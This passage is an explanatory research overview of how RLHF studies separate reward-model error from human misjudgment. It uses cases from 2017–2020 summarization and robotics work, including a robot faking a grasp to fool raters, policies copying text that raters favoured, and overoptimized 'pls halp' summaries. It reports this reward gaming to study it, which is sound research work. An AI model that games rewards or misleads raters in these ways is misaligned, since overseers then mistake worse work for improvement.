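# How researchers tell whether a model exploits reward-model error or human misjudgment

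## Reward-model error and human misjudgment: what each is and how to separate them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write a formula for good work, such as answering a question helpfully, summarizing a text faithfully, or doing a backflip. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that the second model predicts people will prefer.

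A system trained with a reward model can learn behavior that raises its reward without improving what the reward should measure, which is called gaming here. Two different faults can cause this. In reward-model error, the reward model scores an output differently from how the people it imitates would judge it. In human misjudgment, people approve or prefer an output that a better-informed judge would reject. Both faults look the same on a training chart, with the reward rising while the work does not improve.

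The distinction matters because people can still recognize and reject a bad output if only the reward model is wrong about it. For this reason, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that gaming the reward model alone is less harmful. DeepMind (2017) listed the chance for a human to notice and correct undesired behavior during training as a safety advantage of learning from human feedback. This protection fails when people approve the bad output. Collecting more comparisons from the same people, the usual fix for a weak reward model, also fails because it trains the reward model further on their mistake.

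### The training pipeline

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between two video clips, each one to two seconds long. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the same idea to a language model that summarizes Reddit posts. Their method has three steps.

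The first step is to collect comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt x (here, a Reddit post) and two candidate outputs and picks the better one.

Next comes the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, r(x, y). For a pair in which the person preferred output a to output b, training minimizes

loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

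The function σ turns the difference between two scores into the predicted probability that people prefer *a*. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. The loss falls as the model puts more probability on the choices people actually made. Only differences count, so adding 5 to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, and Elo chess ratings follow the same logic.

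In the last step a reinforcement-learning algorithm optimizes the policy, which is the language model under training, seen as a rule for producing outputs. The policy writes something, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward is the score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ].

Here π(y|x) is the probability of output y under the current policy, π₀(y|x) is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.05, the value in Stiennon and colleagues' main runs, an output that has become a thousand times as likely loses about 0.35 points of score. That penalty is mild, equivalent to shifting a preference from 50% to about 59%.

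Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. The second purpose matters more here because a reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons. Those comparisons do little to make its scores match human judgments on off-distribution outputs, which are unlike anything in the set. An algorithm that searches for high scores will tend to find outputs that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers call it overoptimization when training continues past the point where a higher score still means a better output.

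### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the starting model is the average of log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the policy has not changed, and it grows as the policy's outputs become less like the starting model's. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

For one simple method there is a formula. In best-of-n sampling, nobody retrains anything: the starting model writes n outputs and the reward model's favorite is kept. The usual expression for the KL divergence of this procedure is

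log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512. Strictly, the formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved. Their counterexample is a model that can only answer 0 or 1, with equal probability. However large n gets, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same output twice among its n tries. That is a reasonable assumption for a paragraph of text and a bad one for a yes-or-no answer.

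KL divergence works well for measuring optimization within a single method. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and they advise against using it to compare the two. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, the final reinforcement learning policies were 14 and 18 nats from their starting models, compared with 5.2 for best-of-512, but this does not mean that the trained policies exploited the reward model three times as much.

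How much divergence is safe depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a scaling law and then fitted it to experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Under this law, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The budget should therefore grow like log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

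### Three verdicts and an identity

Any output can receive a reward-model score, a human rating and a gold label. The human rating comes from people like those who supplied the training comparisons, working under the same instructions. The gold label is the verdict that a study treats as correct. It may come from an answer key, a full suite of software tests or careful experts with plenty of time, though experts can be wrong too. Wen and colleagues gave the three corresponding rewards separate names.

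Once all three are on the same scale, the gap between the reward model and the truth splits in two:

(reward model − gold) = (reward model − human) + (human − gold).

This is plain arithmetic, since the human rating cancels. The first bracket on the right measures reward-model error and the other measures human misjudgment.

The win rate over a baseline is a convenient common scale. It is the share of prompts on which the new output beats the old model's. Comparisons by people and experts give win rates directly. For the reward model, a researcher applies the logistic function σ to the score difference between the new and baseline outputs on each prompt, then averages the results. This average is a meaningful win rate only if the reward model's probabilities are calibrated, so that outputs it favors at 70% win about 70% of comparisons on familiar material. Gao and colleagues had to rescale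 their reward models' scores after training for this reason.

In an invented example, the reward model predicts after training that the new policy beats the baseline 90% of the time. A new panel of people, who judge the optimized outputs without seeing the scores, prefers the new policy 60% of the time, and experts prefer it 45% of the time. Of the 45-point gap between the reward model and the experts, 30 points are reward-model error and 15 are human misjudgment.

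The smaller error can matter more. A developer who checked only with the panel would catch the 30-point error but still conclude that training had helped a bit, since 60% is above 50%. The experts' 45% means that training made the model worse, so missing the 15-point gap between the panel and the experts would lead the developer to release a bad model.

Win rates are estimates. With 400 independent comparisons per group, each has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the 15-point difference between panel and experts has a standard error of about 3.5. The choice of panel also affects whether an error is counted as reward-model error or human misjudgment. If a researcher recruits better judges for the fresh panel than for the original comparisons, some of the original raters' misjudgment will be counted as reward-model error. Recruiting the same people avoids this, but then the panel's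 results can't be used to measure human misjudgment. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the workforce that trained it. Success shows that the model fits those people's judgments, but does not show that the judgments capture what matters.

### When averages hide the errors

Averages can hide large errors. Suppose the reward model and the panel each prefer the new output on 60 of 100 prompts, so the gap between them is zero. They could still disagree on 40 prompts, if the reward model prefers the new output on 20 where the panel rejects it and rejects it on 20 where the panel prefers it. Further training would then push the policy toward the 20 overrated outputs. The errors in the two columns can also cancel. If the reward model predicts 70%, the panel says 50% and the experts say 70%,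 the reward model appears to match the truth even though each column shows a 20-point error.

The remedy is to look at outputs one by one. With each verdict reduced to favorable or unfavorable, there are eight patterns.

| Reward-model score | Human rating | Gold label | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Approve | Good | Real improvement |
| High | Approve | Bad | Human misjudgment, which the reward model reproduces |
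| High | Reject | Bad | Reward-model error; people can catch it |
| High | Reject | Good | People wrongly reject good work; the reward model departs from them and is right |
| Low | Approve | Good | Reward-model error; good work goes unrewarded |
| Low | Approve | Bad | People wrongly approve; the reward model departs from them and is right |
| Low | Reject | Good | Human misjudgment, which the reward model reproduces; good work goes unrewarded |
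| Low | Reject | Bad | Correct rejection |

An output counts as gaming when it has a high reward-model score but a bad gold label. Researchers need gold labels to distinguish real improvement from errors that people share with the reward model, and human ratings to distinguish those shared errors from ones that people would catch.

The standard example of the shared error is in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to hold its gripper in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle, and raters approved. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. This remedy is informative because it changed what the raters could see without changing how the reward model learns. The one-paragraph account gives no rates, so it doesn't show how often raters were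 fooled.

### Accounting and causes

The identity divides a gap into components, but it does not explain how a behavior came to earn reward. To explain that, a researcher has to ask what would happen if one part of the pipeline were different. Two natural questions are whether the behavior would still earn reward from a perfect imitation of the raters, and whether it would still earn reward from a reward model trained on gold labels.

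The robot hand's fake grasp was rewarded because of human misjudgment, which the reward model had learned accurately. A perfect imitation of the raters would still have rewarded the grasp, while a reward model trained on gold labels, taken from the simulator's record of the object's position, should not have. If a behavior is still rewarded after training on gold labels, that suggests the reward model had too few comparisons or too little capacity.

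The accounting and the causal answer can differ. Suppose hurried raters slightly favor confident answers. A reward model learns this bias and exaggerates it, giving top scores to absurdly overconfident answers that no rater would accept. A new panel rejects those answers, so the whole gap is counted as reward-model error in the accounting. But the reward model learned the bias from the human labels, so training on gold labels would have prevented the gap, as would a reward model that imitated the raters perfectly. The gap therefore can't be attributed to just the reward model or just the raters.

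Researchers can rescore finished outputs with a different judge, which takes little work and shows whether that judge would reward them. Rescoring doesn't show whether a policy trained against that judge from the start would ever have found those outputs. Testing that requires retraining, which takes a full training run.

Christiano and colleagues ran something close to a replacement test in 2017, though their aim was to see whether their method worked. They trained agents on comparisons from people, on comparisons from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, and directly on the true reward. In the robotics tasks, human comparisons were generally between half as efficient and equally as efficient as the program's. Human comparisons worked better in one task, a four-legged walker, apparently because the instructions asked people to favor an upright robot. In the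 Atari game Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. Each human result comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three to five runs, so small differences mean little.

The same paper describes a case of reward-model error with no human misjudgment, because the error-free program made all the comparisons. The task was a variation on Pong, and the comparisons came only from the beginning of training. The reward model captured only part of the true reward from that early play, and the agent optimized that part. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless volleys.

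Gao and colleagues later built a research design on this method, using a large fixed reward model as the rater. Aouad and colleagues use the same design. In such studies the rater is right by definition, so no error is ever attributed to human misjudgment, and "more comparisons bring more true reward" means only that the policy gets closer to whatever the rater prefers.

### Causes that are neither

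Some failures come from neither the reward model nor the raters' judgment. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls it an open question which types of error cause the failures of overoptimized chat models, and he lists optimization error in training the policy as one candidate. Four other causes are common enough that researchers need to check for them before attributing a failure to the reward model or the raters.

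Vague instructions count as human misjudgment here, even though a rater who follows them has done nothing wrong. For example, Ziegler and colleagues told their raters to penalize inaccurate summaries but did not tell them to penalize copying, and the trained model copied whole sentences.

Labels also contain random noise, because raters misclick, tire and waver on close calls. When Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four summaries, two raters chose the same one 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even the researchers agreed with one another only 61% of the time. Christiano and colleagues' reward model allows for such slips by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Noise averages out across raters, but a misjudgment that most of them share does not. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority vote of three raters agreed with researchers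 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single rater. Random noise also gives a policy little to exploit. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, it changes the constant in the scaling law but not the law's form.

Labeling slips are hard to separate from misjudgment, though, even by correcting the labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models labeling in two stages: a person forms a real intention, and then outside factors may flip the recorded label, with a probability that varies from pair to pair. If that probability rises with, say, the length of the worse answer, the errors favor long answers, and a policy can learn to write them. Such errors can fairly be called misjudgment. In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers reversed the human labels that a model disagreed with, 25% of one public dataset and 20% of another. Training on the reversed labels raised the win rate over the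 starting model from 51.0% to 55.7% on the first and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the second. So a fair number of the original labels were probably wrong, but we can't tell from this result whether the raters slipped or were fooled.

Sometimes raters lack information they need. Stiennon and colleagues were surprised that their raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the summary published with it. They looked at the 20 most lopsided of 143 cases. In 13 of them, the published summary left out a key point. The researchers noted that such summaries are often written for readers who have already seen the headline, but the dataset did not include headlines. The raters judged sensibly from what they had. The robot hand case is similar, since its raters lacked depth information, but there the policy had learned to exploit that gap.

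Bad behavior can also come from a bug in the training code. In one run by Ziegler and colleagues, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The reversed reward trained the model to write the text raters disliked most, and the reversed penalty kept that text fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The reward model and the raters had both been right about that text. When a behavior spreads during training even though the reward model scores it low, that points to a bug.

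## Human ratings of optimized summaries, 2017 to 2020

The most direct way to check a trained model is to show people its outputs and ask what they think. Three projects did this for text-summarization models between 2017 and 2020. In 2017, people disliked the summaries even though the reward was high. In 2019, the raters liked the summaries but the researchers didn't. In 2020, the raters liked the summaries more as training went on, but eventually they stopped liking them at all.

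### A word-overlap score as the reward

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to summarize news articles. Their reward was ROUGE rather than a reward model's score. ROUGE is a formula that compares a summary with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both summaries in the same order, with gaps allowed. Each count gives a precision P, the matched share of the model's summary, and a recall R, the matched share of the reference. The score is 2PR/(P + R), usually multiplied by 100. The formula doesn't measure whether sentences are complete or make sense.

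For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling words from its probabilities and another by always choosing the most likely word. Training made the sampled summary more probable if it had the higher ROUGE-L score and less probable if it had the lower one. Paulus and colleagues also trained a version that combined this objective with supervised learning, in which the model learns to predict the next word of the reference summary. The supervised part kept the text close to natural language, much as the KL penalty does in later work.

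They then took 100 test articles and had five workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, score each summary from 1 to 10. The workers didn't know which model had written which summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
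| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE had the best ROUGE scores here and the worst human scores. Its usual fault was a string of short, broken sentences toward the end. Its summary of an article about a Formula 1 race trailed off into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." but scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the supervised model's summary scored 41.6. When the researchers tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), a later paper on the same task, left the ROUGE-only model's scores out of its comparison because the model's summaries were hard to read.

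Nobody rated the model's outputs during training, so human misjudgment can't have produced the broken sentences. The fault was in the reward, and ordinary readers noticed it at once. But ROUGE is only a loose stand-in for a reward model, because nobody had fitted it to human choices. One might expect a reward learned from people's preferences to do better.

### A model that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues tried this in 2019. They started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For each of two datasets, raters hired through Scale AI picked the best of four summaries about 60,000 times. One dataset was Reddit posts, with the posters' own summaries as references, and the other was news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

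Throughout training, raters judged outputs from the current policy, and the researchers used their judgments to retrain the reward model 19 times. This should keep reward-model error down, because the reward model is regularly updated on the kind of text the policy currently produces.

For the final evaluation, three raters compared summaries of each of 1,024 test articles per dataset. The majority preferred the trained policy's summary to the human-written reference on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues found these numbers worrying. They examined the policy's summaries and found that it copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news.

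The policy copied selectively. On Reddit, it opened its summary with the first three words of the post 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a word like "hi" or "so". The researchers couldn't attribute this to the reward model, because the starting model also skipped such openings.

The table compares this policy with the alternatives. The copying rates come from OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post about the project. For the accuracy counts, the researchers themselves judged whether the source text supported everything in the summary, using 30 articles per dataset. Each cell gives the Reddit figure first and the news figure second.

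| Summaries | Sentences copied | Accurate, out of 30 | How often raters preferred the trained policy to these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 | – |
| Starting model | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 | 96% / 91% |
| Supervised model | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 | 97% / 80% |
| Supervised, then human feedback | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 | 80% / 74% |
| First three sentences of the source | all | not counted | 45% / 40% |
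| Human-written references | 1% / 3% | not counted | 96% / 84% |

Reward-model error is a poor explanation for the high win rates, because the win rates come directly from people, who never saw the reward model's scores. The raters preferred the copies, and the reward model also scored them highly. OpenAI's researchers disagreed, finding the reference summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

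The project also ran a version in which all 60,000 labels came from the starting model's outputs, so the reward model was never trained on the policy's later outputs. Raters preferred the policy trained with ongoing labels on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, and the researchers noticed that the policy trained without them often wrote inaccurate summaries. This gap is what one would expect if new labels correct a reward model's errors, though they did not stop the copying. Training runs vary a lot, so the gap may partly be luck.

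### Why the raters preferred copies

The simplest explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying, and for news they also required raters to mark down any quotation that didn't appear word for word. The starting model sometimes copied, which produced true statements, so training reinforced copying. On this account, the raters followed their instructions and the policy improved by becoming more accurate. The supervised model paraphrased badly, often swapping names or splicing sentences together in ways that made them false.

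Accuracy can't be the whole story, though, and a little arithmetic shows why. Imagine a rater who cares only about accuracy and tosses a coin when two summaries are both accurate or both inaccurate. If a share *a* of the policy's summaries and a share *q* of the competitor's are accurate, this rater prefers the policy with probability

1/2 + (a − q)/2.

On Reddit, *a* is 26/30. Against the starting model, where *q* is 6/30, the formula gives 83%, but the real raters chose the policy 96% of the time. Against the references, the formula gives about 50% if the references were about as accurate as the copies, and at most 93% if every reference is inaccurate. These numbers are rough because there are only 30 articles, but accuracy alone does not explain the 96%.

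Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters were relying on whether a summary was copied, because that is much quicker to check than whether it is good. OpenAI described the rule a hurried rater might follow: "if the summary copies, then select it." The labeling system may have made this hard to catch. Scale AI mixed in test questions with known answers to identify poor workers, but the test summaries all came from the starting model, so as the policy changed, workers could in principle tell the test questions from the real ones. By the time the system flagged a poor worker, some of that worker's labels might already have gone into the reward model.

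The agreement rates give some support to the suspicion. Two researchers judged a sample of 100 comparisons that several raters had already judged. On Reddit summaries, researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time, and raters agreed with each other 46% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues give the agreement rate between a researcher and a rater as 46% in their main text and 38% in an appendix. The main text looks like it repeats the rate between raters by mistake, so 38% is probably correct.

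If raters applied the researchers' standard but less carefully, a rater should agree with a researcher more often than with another rater, because only one of the two would be careless. This happened on another of the project's tasks, picking the happiest continuation of a story, where researchers and raters agreed 44% of the time and raters agreed with each other 38% of the time. On Reddit summaries the order was reversed, which suggests that the raters shared a standard the researchers didn't hold. The margins of error are 5 points and 2 points, so this is only a hint. The comparisons also came from the starting model, before the policy had learned to copy.

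The 2020 project gives a better test because Stiennon and colleagues used the same two sources of text but trained their raters much more carefully. On news, those raters also preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary, scoring them 6.23 and 5.54 out of 7. After adjusting for length, the scores were closer, at 5.68 and 5.54. The researchers reviewed the 20 most lopsided cases and agreed with the raters. Besides leaving out key points, 10 of those 20 references contained information that wasn't in the article. So on news, much of the 2019 raters' preference for copied text was probably justified.

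On Reddit posts, by contrast, the 2019 raters preferred the first three sentences of a post to the poster's own summary 97% of the time, while simple copying did poorly with the 2020 raters. This is the best evidence that the 2019 raters were misjudging, but the two tests don't match exactly. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues kept only posters' summaries between 24 and 48 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word) because they found that very short ones were usually bad. Some of the 97% may therefore reflect bad summaries by the posters. The copied baseline in the 2020 paper's published examples was also two sentences long instead of three.

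Ziegler and colleagues could have separated the explanations by telling half the raters to penalize copying, or paying half of them by the hour, and checking whether the preference for copies persisted. They report no such experiment. They warn against evaluating a model with the workforce that trained it, and add that training gives a model an incentive to exploit quirks in how those people label. This warning applies to their own 96% figure. They published samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

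The bug described earlier, which left the model writing sexually explicit text, was neither reward-model error nor human misjudgment. The researchers were asleep, and the run finished before anyone noticed. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting raters stop training, much as any worker in a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the production line. That would catch a bug like this one, but it wouldn't have stopped the copying, since the raters saw nothing wrong with it.

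### Training the raters

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues tried to improve the labels. They stopped collecting them during training runs and instead gathered large batches, retraining the reward model on all the labels collected so far. In a 2020 post about the project, OpenAI reports that it hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they judged. This removed one reason to rush, though the team still considered speed when deciding which contractors to keep.

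New raters first completed a paid training round on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had picked and why. The researchers kept raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After that, 10 to 20% of each rater's questions came from a common pool so the researchers could compare raters. The researchers also provided a chat room for hard cases and held office hours and occasional video calls. They dismissed the weakest raters.

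The instructions also changed, and listed six qualities in rough order of importance, starting with whether the summary captures the essence of the post. Before comparing two summaries, raters had to write down their interpretation of each one without having seen the post. This step was meant to expose ambiguity. It was also useful because raters who hadn't read the post couldn't check a summary for copying and had to read it as a summary.

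In 2020, raters agreed with researchers on 77% (±2) of two-way choices, while researchers agreed with each other on 73% (±4). The margins overlap, so this doesn't mean that the raters were better than the researchers. The 77% also can't be compared directly with the 38% from 2019, because guessing is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. One way to adjust for this is to calculate (observed − chance)/(1 − chance), which is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect agreement. In 2019 that gives 17% between researchers and raters and 48% among researchers. In 2020 it gives 54% and 46%. By this measure, raters' agreement with researchers rose from well below the researchers' agreement with each other to about the same level.

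The 77% covers only pairs of summaries from one supervised model, the material for which the team had the most researcher labels. Trust in the result should rest on the main evaluation, which included the optimized policies. There, raters agreed with researchers, and with each other, 73% of the time. They preferred summaries from the larger policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, to the human-written Reddit summaries about 70% of the time. Length explains some of this preference, because raters liked longer summaries and the policies learned to write close to the length limit. After adjusting for length, the figure is about 65%.

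### Optimizing against one reward model at many strengths

Stiennon and colleagues then asked how far they could optimize against a reward model before it stopped being useful. They trained a range of policies against a frozen, earlier version with 1.3 billion parameters, changing only the strength of the KL penalty. The policy moved 3.8 nats from its starting model with a penalty coefficient β of 0.10, 9.4 nats with 0.07, and 19 nats with 0.05. The most extreme policy whose samples they published had moved 250 nats. Raters compared summaries from these policies with the human-written references, and the researchers plotted the results beside the win rates the reward model predicted.

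With light optimization, the summaries improved and human ratings rose. With more, the predicted win rate kept climbing while the actual win rate leveled off and then fell. Among the most heavily optimized policies, a higher predicted score went with a lower human rating. Choosing between two of these policies by predicted score would therefore tend to pick the worse one, making it less reliable than choosing at random.

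The failure is obvious in the samples from the 250-nat policy. One summary describes a man of 28 who wants to take up gymnastics as a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" the hobby. Many of the summaries follow the same pattern. They describe someone stubbornly doing something "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", say this is "negatively effecting" their life, and end with a vulgar demand for change and "pls halp". The researchers note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts. They are also long, which raters liked in moderation.

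The error here was in the reward model, because the same raters whose choices had trained it rejected the result. A perfect imitation of those raters would have given these summaries low scores. The policy had come to produce text unlike anything in the comparisons, using a formula that the reward model overrated for every summary.

Part of the formula may have come from the guidelines for scoring summaries, which said that a good summary should match the purpose of the post, for example to ask for advice. More than half the posts came from a relationships forum where people ask for advice, so it was sensible for raters to prefer summaries that kept the question. A reward model could easily learn a cruder rule, that pleading for help is good in itself. In tests with edited summaries, a later reward model of the same size often favored a needless request for advice. If this explanation is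 right, the raters' judgment was fine and the reward model overgeneralized from it.

OpenAI reports that the best summaries had roughly the same predicted reward as the top 1% of human-written references. In this experiment, a policy whose average predicted reward was far above that level had probably been optimized past the point where its summaries were best, so a developer could treat such a score as a warning sign. With other reward models, quality may start to decline at a different point.

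The curve provides little evidence about misjudgment. It shows that these raters could recognize terrible summaries, but not whether the summaries at the top of the curve were as good as the raters thought, since any error the raters shared with the reward model would push both lines up together. The raters' agreement with the researchers is some reassurance. It also helps that a Reddit post is short enough for a rater to check every claim in a summary against it. Raters couldn't check summaries of long documents, or technical answers, as thoroughly.

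The 2019 result is incomplete in a different way, because it shows that raters and researchers disagreed, and calling this human misjudgment assumes the researchers were right. Ziegler and colleagues counted accuracy on 30 articles per dataset and admit they were uneasy about reporting their own judgments. Later evidence suggests that the raters' judgments of news summaries had some merit.

### The same raters again, or new people

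A fresh panel of judges can consist of the original raters or of new ones. The choice determines which errors the panel can find.

| Who judges | What a disappointing verdict can reveal | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The original raters, with the original instructions | The reward model mispredicts these raters | Any mistake the raters share with the reward model |
| New people from the same pool, with the original instructions | The policy has also fitted the tastes of particular raters | Mistakes common to the whole pool, or caused by the instructions |
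| People with better instructions, more time or more knowledge | The original raters' misjudgment as well | Which of the two errors is responsible, unless the original raters judge the same outputs |

The original raters are the right people for detecting reward-model error, because the test depends on how they would judge a summary. Stiennon and colleagues used their own raters, which strengthens their optimization curve but weakens the 70% win rate over human-written summaries, for the reason Ziegler and colleagues gave. The problem was more serious in Ziegler and colleagues' own evaluation, because their raters agreed so poorly with the researchers. The Mechanical Turk workers in the 2017 study had no part in training, so their verdict is independent of it, unlike those of the later raters.

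A good panel study would start by choosing policies at several levels of optimization, including the untrained starting model, and having each generate outputs for prompts not used in training. Judges compare each output with a fixed baseline, such as a human-written reference, in random order and without knowing which is which. The researchers compute the reward model's predicted win rate on the same pairs, so that any gap between it and the judges' win rate comes from the judging and not from a different mix of prompts.

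Repeating a comparison whose result should stay constant also helps researchers avoid mistaking a change in the raters for a change in the policy. Stiennon and colleagues worried that their raters' standards might drift over the months, so they included some pairs of supervised-model summaries and reference summaries in most batches. Raters preferred one to the other at about the same rate throughout.

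The most informative version has two groups judge the same outputs, but it is also the most expensive. Suppose the original raters prefer the policy's output on 65% of pairs and new raters with identical instructions prefer it on 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, a study needs roughly 1,500 independent comparisons from each group, more than the 1,024 articles per comparison in the 2019 evaluation. If both groups judge the same pairs, the study needs fewer comparisons, because hard prompts then affect both groups alike.

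### Better labels or larger models

The 2020 policies were clearly better than the 2019 ones, but people disagreed about why. Stiennon and colleagues emphasized their work with raters. OpenAI also partly credits larger reward models and policies. In online discussion at the time, some practitioners leaned toward model size as the explanation. They argued that a small reward model may be unable to learn a subtle preference from a limited number of comparisons, however good the labels are.

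Stiennon and colleagues found that larger reward models predicted the raters' choices better. They trained seven models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on different amounts of data. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Going from the 774 million parameters used in 2019 to 6.7 billion is about three doublings, so this trend would predict a gain of five or six points. Discarding labels from the raters who agreed least with others didn't help, and low-confidence labels were worth keeping. This suggests that cleaning up the new dataset would have gained little, though the effect on the old one could have been different.

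Some of the improvement in 2020 may also have come from the policies' starting point. The 2020 policies started from a model already trained to imitate human-written summaries, while the main 2019 policy started from a raw language model. When Ziegler and colleagues also tried starting from a supervised model, the share of copied sentences on Reddit was 6% instead of 71%.

Even when the policy started from a supervised model, though, training on the 2019 labels increased the share of sentences it copied, from 3% to 6% on Reddit and from 16% to 30% on news. The 2020 labels had no consistent effect on copying, which Stiennon and colleagues measured as the share of word pairs in a summary that follow the source text. Human feedback raised this share from 49% to 53% in their smaller model and lowered it from 49% to 46% in their larger one. Better labels seem to explain the difference between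 the 2019 and 2020 results, although the drop in the larger model suggests that size may also have contributed.

The accuracy figures can't settle the question, because they measure how well a reward model predicts its own raters' choices. A larger reward model trained on the 2019 labels would presumably have predicted the raters' preference for copying better, and the policy would have copied just as much or more. Using a larger reward model can reduce reward-model error, which was the problem with the overoptimized summaries, but when raters approve of the wrong thing, fixing it requires different labels. Neither project reports the direct test, which would be to train a large reward model on the 2019 labels and show the resulting summaries to the 2020 raters.

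## Agreement between reward models and people on familiar and unfamiliar outputs

A researcher can check the reward model on pairs of outputs instead of asking a panel how good a policy's outputs are. A person chooses the better output in each pair, and the researcher counts how often the reward model scores that output higher. The researcher does this first with ordinary outputs, like those in the reward model's training data, and then with optimized or otherwise off-distribution ones.

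A reward model may agree with people less often on pairs of unfamiliar outputs because it is failing or because those pairs are harder to judge. If they are harder to judge, people will also agree with each other less often, so the researcher needs to know how often two people agree on the same kind of pair.

### Agreement rates for summaries

Stiennon and colleagues published all of these rates for their summarization project. In the table, both summaries in a pair come from the same model, and the ± figures are standard errors. The reward model has 6.7 billion parameters and was not trained on news.

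| Source of both summaries | Two raters agree | Reward model agrees with a rater |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, 1.3 billion parameters, Reddit | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 70.8% ± 1.8 |
| Supervised model, 6.7 billion, Reddit | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.1 |
| Trained policy, 6.7 billion, Reddit | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 62.3% ± 2.1 |
| Supervised model, 6.7 billion, news | 66.9% ± 4.3 | 66.5% ± 1.3 |

The reward model's agreement with raters was seven or eight points lower on the trained policy's summaries than on the supervised models'. The raters' agreement with one another fell by at least as much, so the drop alone doesn't show that the reward model was wrong. The researchers also agreed with one another less often on pairs from a single trained policy, about 65% of the time, compared with about 80% when one summary came from a supervised model and the other from a person. Training probably makes a policy's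 summaries more similar in quality, so it is harder to pick the better one.

ROUGE, the word-overlap score, did worse, agreeing with raters about 57% of the time on the supervised models' summaries and 50% on the trained policy's, which is no better than guessing.

Harder comparisons could therefore explain the reward model's whole decline, but there are too few data to be sure. A standard error of 5.9 points corresponds to about 70 independent comparisons. The reward model's lead of 1.9 points over the raters has a 95% margin of about 12 points, so it could actually trail them by 10. Reducing the standard error of the raters' figure to 2 points would take about 600 pairs, each judged by two people. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs.

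The trained policy's summaries were also fairly familiar to the reward model, which had probably trained on summaries from earlier policies, and raters liked the new summaries. The agreement rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the reward model would match people's judgments of a policy as heavily optimized as the one that wrote "pls halp".

### The agreement ceiling

A reward model that agrees with raters as often as they agree with each other can still have more to learn.

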